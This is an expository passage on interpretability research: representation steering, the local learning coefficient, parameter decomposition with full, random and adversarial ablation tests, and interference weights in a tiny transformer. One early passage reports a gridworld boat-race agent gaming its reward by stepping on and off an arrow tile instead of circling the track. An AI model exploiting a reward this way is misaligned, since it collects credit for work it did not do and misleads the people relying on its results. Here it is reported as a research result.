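One experiment steered a vision transformer with 22 million weights towards different internal representations while holding its logits nearly constant on 512 photographs. The representations were compared using linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), which measures how closely two networks agree on which images are similar. The steering changed the weights by only 1.3% of their norm and lowered top-1 accuracy on ImageNet by less than 1%. Yet by this measure, the new network was less similar to the original than any of seven other trained models or an untrained one. Random noise that lowered accuracy by as much left the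 similarity above 0.98, so general damage doesn't explain the result.

Low CKA is still weak evidence of a different mechanism. Linear CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, so a large new component of the activations that later layers don't use would lower CKA without changing the useful computation. The memory networks provide better evidence, because the researchers could examine how each network stored its memories.

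Keeping an agent's reward constant is a looser requirement than keeping its outputs constant, because many sequences of actions can earn the same reward. In the boat race, a small gridworld, an agent is supposed to circle a track of eight tiles. It gains 3 points each time it enters one of four arrow tiles clockwise and loses 1 point for every move. A full lap earns 12 − 8 = 4 points in eight moves. Stepping off an arrow tile and back on earns 3 − 2 = 1 point in two moves. Both strategies average half a point per move, so an agent could switch from circling the track to exploiting the reward this way without changing its average reward.

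Huang and colleagues trained ten agents on their true progress around the track, and all ten learned to circle it. They then steered each agent towards different actions while preserving its points. Three of the ten stepped on and off a single arrow tile, making no net progress. Because the steering favoured different behaviour, three in ten does not estimate how often ordinary training leads to this exploit. The researchers note that an agent trained on the points alone finds the exploit without steering.

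### The local learning coefficient

The Hessian can't distinguish a weight that has no effect from one along which the loss rises as the fourth power of the distance. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, does so by measuring volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε approaches zero, V(ε) shrinks roughly as ε^λ. Lau and colleagues introduced the exponent λ as the local learning coefficient in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023).

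| Loss | Second derivative at 0 | Values of x with loss below ε | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 2 | between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| x⁴ | 0 | between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| 0 (x has no effect) | 0 | all | 0 |

At ε = 0.0001, x can move by 0.01 under the first loss and by 0.1 under the second. But a lower coefficient does not make long moves safe. At x = 10, the first loss is 100 and the second is 10,000.

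If the Hessian of a network with N weights has full rank, λ is N/2, and each weight that has no effect lowers it by ½. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore treat 2λ as an effective number of parameters. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) shows that the rank of the Hessian can't exceed 2λ, but it can be lower. For example, suppose a spare linear unit has an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b that are both zero. Changing either one alone has no effect, but changing both adds a term proportional to ab to the output, and the loss rises as (ab)². All the second derivatives are zero at that point, so the Hessian has rank 0, but λ is ½.

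Real networks are rarely exactly degenerate, so Bushnaq and colleagues propose measuring the coefficient at a chosen ε instead of in the limit as ε goes to zero. For the loss c²x² + x⁴ with c = 0.1, the coefficient is close to 1/2 when ε is far below c⁴ = 0.0001, because the quadratic term dominates there, and close to 1/4 when ε is far above c⁴. The paper puts the boundary at c^(1/4), which appears to be a mistake. They also replace the training loss with a function-matching loss. How to choose ε remains an open problem.

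### Matching outputs do not fix the mechanism

Two networks can agree on every test example and still compute their answers differently. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows that function and internal representation can vary independently in deep linear networks. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) extends part of this result to nonlinear networks. A simplified model that reproduces a network's answers is therefore weak evidence about how the network works. Intervening on the network's activations and testing it on unfamiliar inputs can distinguish mechanisms that give the same answers on ordinary test data.

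The same problem affects comparisons between networks and brains. Brain-Score rates vision models by how well their activations predict recordings from the visual system of monkeys. Huang and colleagues steered one highly ranked model to higher and lower scores while keeping its outputs almost the same. The two versions' scores differed by about 0.10 on the recordings used for steering and by 0.039 on new images and recording sites. By comparison, the scores of seven architectures spanned 0.074.

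The mechanism that training finds is still worth studying, because predicting or repairing a trained network requires understanding the particular mechanism it uses, however many alternatives exist nearby. Training also seems to reach only a narrow range of the possible solutions. Fifty independently trained memory networks had very similar representations by CKA, although their weights were far apart, while the steered walks spread much more widely. This evidence is limited because unsteered walks also stayed close to the original by CKA, even though the fixed points vanished in one of them. Counting the fixed points in all fifty networks would be a more direct test.

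Noise may be one reason for the narrow range. Braun and colleagues prove that linear networks that tolerate noise in their weights have much less freedom in their representations, which must be specific to the task. If ordinary training favours such networks, different runs should tend towards similar mechanisms.

However, training can maintain solutions other than the one it finds. Huang and colleagues resumed SGD from the steered memory networks for 8,000 steps. The task loss fell, but the networks stayed near their new weights and kept the altered properties. The original mechanism is special mainly because training reaches it from random starting weights.

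## Testing whether a set of directions is sufficient

Removing a direction tests whether a network depends on it. An experimenter can test whether the directions they have identified are all that the network uses on a given input by keeping those directions and removing everything else. An unchanged output suggests that the kept directions are sufficient, but it can also happen by chance.

### Components that cancel

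Suppose a network's weights are the sum of three components. On one input, they contribute 2, 3 and −3 logits to the right answer's lead over its only rival, so the lead is 2. Removing the second and third components leaves the lead at 2, as it would if only the first component mattered. But the removed components both have large effects, which cancel. Removing only the second would reduce the lead to −1 and make the answer wrong.

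The danger is greater when an algorithm searches for a set that passes the test, because it can exploit such cancellations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case. The components are several unrelated networks, each as good as the original at one of its tasks, plus one more component equal to the original weights minus the sum of the others. Together they add up to the original network, and on every task one component gives the right output by itself. Yet the components may have nothing to do with how the original network works.

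To exclude such cases, they require that the network's output stay the same when unneeded components are removed partly or fully, in any combination.

### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun and colleagues try to split a network's weights θ into components P₁, P₂ and so on, most of which the network doesn't need for any one input. Each component is a vector in the space of all the weights. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, minimises the sum of three terms, with adjustable multipliers on the second and third.

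The faithfulness term is ‖θ − ΣP_c‖². It makes the components add up to the original weights.

The minimality term is D(f(x|θ), f(x|Σs_cP_c)). For each input x, the method estimates how important each component P_c is, sets s_c to 1 for the most important components and to 0 for the rest, and runs the network with the weights Σs_cP_c. D measures the difference between this output and the original network's output, for example by KL divergence.

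The simplicity term is Σ s_c|λ|^p, summed over the singular values λ of every weight matrix in each component, with p between 0 and 1. It favours components that occupy few matrices and have low rank. With p = ½, |λ|^p is 1 for a single singular value of 1 but adds up to 1.68 for two singular values of 0.71, which have the same total squared size. Without this term, the whole network could count as one component and satisfy the other two terms perfectly.

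Testing every combination of removals would take far too many runs, so the method estimates importance from gradients:

A_c(x) = √[(1/d) Σₒ (∇fₒᵀP_c)²]

Here d is the number of outputs, and ∇fₒ is the gradient of output o with respect to the weights. Each product ∇fₒᵀP_c estimates how much output o would change if component c were removed. In the example above, with the lead as the only output, the three components score 2, 3 and 3. The gradient estimate therefore detects the cancelling pair that full removal misses.

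The estimate fails where the output responds nonlinearly. Suppose an attention head splits its attention between two tokens, and one component supplies the whole difference of 10 between their attention scores. The favoured token then receives 99.995% of the attention. The attention curve is almost flat there, so the gradient estimate is that removing the component will lower this share by 0.045 percentage points. Removing it actually lowers the share to 50%, a drop about 1,100 times as large as the estimate.

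The method worked on small artificial networks whose correct decomposition was known. One computed 100 simple functions with 50 hidden units, and the method found a component for each function. Removing a random half of the components usually changed the output little if the component for the active function was kept, and far more if it was removed. A few components also carried part of a second function. But the method needed careful tuning, and each component took as much memory as the whole network.

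### Full, random and worst-case removal

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced memory use by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. A subcomponent of a 768 by 3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers to store instead of 2.4 million.

They also replaced the gradient estimate with direct tests. A small auxiliary network predicts the importance g of each subcomponent on the current input, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by

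m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays whole, while one with importance 0 keeps a random fraction of its strength. Training penalises changes in the output and also penalises high importance, because otherwise the auxiliary network could mark everything as essential and nothing would ever be tested.

A random draw rarely finds the most damaging combination. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, Goodfire, 2026) therefore adds an adversary, which adjusts the values of r by gradient ascent to change the output as much as possible. The adversary can weaken only what the auxiliary network has marked as unimportant.

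These are the results for the example, if the +2 component counts as essential and the other two don't.

| Treatment of the +3 and −3 components | Lead of the right answer | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 2 | 0 |
| Both fully removed | 2 | 0 |
| Random fractions removed | between −1 and 5, wrong in 5.6% of draws | 0.08 on average |
| Worst case: only +3 removed | −1 | 0.83 |

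The set passes the first test but fails the other two. If all three components were marked as essential, the set would pass every test because there would be nothing left to remove.

A short calculation shows what the random test measures. Because KL divergence is quadratic for small changes, and the removed fraction of each component averages ½ with a variance of 1/12, the expected divergence for components with importance 0 is

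¼ × (effect of removing them all together) + 1/12 × (sum of the effects of removing each alone)

Full removal measures only the joint effect, which is zero for a cancelling pair. The random test's result also includes a twelfth of the sum of the separate effects. In the example, that sum is 0.94 in the quadratic approximation, so they contribute about 0.08.

### Results on a language model

Goodfire's researchers applied the adversarial method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They split its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. On average, the auxiliary network marked 205 as at least somewhat important at each position in a text. Doubling or quadrupling the number of available subcomponents did not increase the number in use, which suggests that the method doesn't divide the network more finely just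 because more are available.

They then measured the loss on new text. All rows except the first leave out a small remainder, which is the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All | 2.72 |
| Unimportant ones weakened by random amounts | 2.84 |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

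An increase of 0.2 is substantial. With only the subcomponents with importance above zero, the model did no better than the original model had after 12% of its training.

Random removal did less damage than full removal, although it is meant to be the stricter test. According to the formula, if the removed parts did not interact, random removal would raise the loss by about a third as much as full removal, because it leaves half of each part in place on average. Full removal raised the loss by 0.22, so random removal should have raised it by about 0.07, but the measured rise was 0.12. Some cancellation among the removed parts would account for the excess, but so could the subcomponents of intermediate importance, which random removal weakens and full removal leaves intact.

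Bushnaq and colleagues left the full-removal test out of their training objective. They report that including it produces almost perfect scores without capturing more of the model's computation.

The adversarial test's results are reported as KL divergence from the original output, which can't be compared directly with the losses above. The divergence depended heavily on how long the adversary searched.

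| Adversary's search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The subcomponents marked as important are therefore not strictly sufficient. Some combinations of the supposedly unimportant ones can still wreck the output, and a short search doesn't find the worst combinations.

### Six subcomponents or 150

The difference between the tests is clearest on a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The Goodfire researchers searched for the subcomponents behind this prediction in two ways. One search required only that the prediction hold when all other subcomponents were removed, and it found six. The other also required the prediction to hold under random and adversarial removal, and it found 150. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports the probability of "her" under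 each test.

| Kept set | Everything else removed | Random removal | Adversarial removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Some of the six directions carry the information that the subject is female from "princess" to "lost", and the others respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. They also work on "The lady lost". But keeping only these six makes the model more confident in "her" than the intact model is, because the search could discard everything that favours other words. Those discarded parts are active in the intact model, and the six can't outweigh them if an adversary removes whatever else supports "her".

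The random test did not help in this example, since the six scored even better on it than on full removal. They could do so because the score was the probability of one chosen word, "her". A cancelling pair disturbs the original output in both directions. KL divergence counts either disturbance as an error, but this score improves when a disturbance makes "her" more likely. The set of 150 has the same weakness, since it raises the probability from 0.586 to 1. A stricter search would require the kept set to reproduce the original 0.586.

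Full removal can also make parts that the model needs look unnecessary. On the prompt "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing five attention subcomponents in the second layer of the intact model reduced this to 0.015. With everything outside the selected set already fully removed, the probability stayed at about 1 when the same five were removed from the set. With adversarial removal outside the set, it fell to 0.021, close to the result in the intact model.

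### How strict the test should be

The case for the adversarial test is that explanations of single inputs should combine into an explanation of the whole network. Suppose that in the three-component example a second input needs the −3 component but not the +3. Combining the two explanations keeps +2 and −3, which gives the wrong answer for the first input. This could not happen if the components marked as unneeded for the first input were harmless in every combination.

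But a decomposition that most people would accept can also fail an adversarial test. Suppose 100 unneeded components each change the lead slightly, half by +0.1 and half by −0.1. Removing components at random typically changes the lead by about 0.3, but an adversary that removes all the positive ones and no others changes it by 5. No ordinary edit would remove exactly that half.

Bushnaq and colleagues have not settled how much robustness to require. They suggest checking that the decomposition survives the ablations a researcher would realistically perform. This standard is reasonable for someone planning a particular edit, but it means that "sufficient" has to be defined relative to a family of removals. They also think a better decomposition could withstand much stronger adversaries than theirs does.

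### Directions from output differences

In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) look for a small sufficient set of directions without removing anything. For each input x, they take the network's output y on another random input and compute the gradient ∇D(f(x), y) with respect to the weights. This gradient shows how small weight changes would move the output on x towards or away from y. Using the network's own output on x as y would make the gradient zero.

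They train two matrices to compress these gradients. The first matrix, V_in, turns a gradient into one score per direction. The method keeps only the largest scores, and the second matrix, V_out, rebuilds the gradient from them. Training minimises

‖∇D − V_out Λ V_in ∇D‖ / ‖∇D‖

where Λ sets all but the largest scores to zero. The columns of V_out are the directions.

In a toy network that stores five inputs in two hidden units, the method found five directions, one per input. Shifting the weights along one direction mainly changed the corresponding output. The rebuilt gradients had an error of 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference between inputs that are active at the same time.

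This is a weaker kind of sufficiency than parameter decomposition aims for. The directions may be enough to describe how the output responds to small weight changes, but they need not add up to the network's weights or produce its output on their own. A direction and its opposite are equivalent here, so the decomposition doesn't specify how much of a direction the trained network contains. An experimenter who wants to ablate the direction has to compute that amount, vᵀθ, separately. The method would detect a cancelling pair, since each member affects the gradient, but it would barely detect the component in the saturated attention head, for the same reason that the gradient estimate nearly missed it.

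### Weights that do more harm than good

All these tests treat a part as important if removing it changes the output, but some parts make the output worse. In the Anthropic study *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured how common such parts are in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights.

The model passes information between its parts through vectors of 256 numbers. The researchers multiplied out its matrices to get the strength of each direct connection, such as from an input token to a predicted next token, and called these connections virtual weights. To make the feed-forward layer easier to read, they described it with a transcoder, a wider layer of 4,096 units trained to imitate it, and carried the transcoder's error separately. This gave 331 million virtual weights, over a hundred times the number of real weights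 in the model. The model can't set them all independently, so making one connection useful gives others a strength that serves no purpose. The researchers call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

For example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" raises the probability of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection has any effect, it makes the prediction worse. It persists because other parts of the model almost always outweigh it.

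Turner and colleagues gave each virtual weight two scores, effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness estimates the KL divergence from removing the weight, ½E[aᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)a], where a is the vector of the weight's contributions to the logits and p is the vector of predicted probabilities. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, which is negative for a harmful weight.

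For a connection that adds w to the logit of one token, with current probability p, removal changes the loss by

log(1 − p(1 − e^(−w))), plus w if that token is the correct one

If w = 2 and p = 0.01, removing the connection lowers the loss by 0.009 when another token is correct and raises it by 1.99 when the connection's own token is correct. The connection helps on average only if its token is correct more than about 1 time in 230. A helpful connection and a harmful one can therefore have the same effectiveness, and telling them apart takes a great deal of text.

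In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 48% were helpful on average, 13% had no effect, and the rest were harmful, though many of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The total harm was about 8% of the total help. The most effective weights were nearly all helpful, and within each type of connection the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful.

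Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Tens of millions of virtual weights still remained, far more than the number of real weights in the model. Turner and colleagues think a different choice of units might give a sparser description.

A large effect under ablation is good evidence of function in this model, but a moderate one isn't. Recording the change in loss as well as the change in output distinguishes function from interference. This distinction also helps explain how a selected set of directions can outperform the original network, since the selection may have removed interference along with the other directions it left out.

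The study also found a cancelling pair in a trained model. One transcoder unit responds to line breaks, but its strongest positive direct inputs come from a token's position in the text. Position also reaches the unit through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect, so the two effects add up to a roughly constant value. Someone who cut only one of these paths would change the unit's activity and might conclude that it tracks position.

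No edit to the real model can remove just one virtual weight. The direct connections between tokens alone number 4,096 × 4,096, or about 17 million, and they all come from two matrices with a total of 2.1 million weights. Any change to those matrices alters many connections at once, so removing a harmful one can also damage helpful ones.
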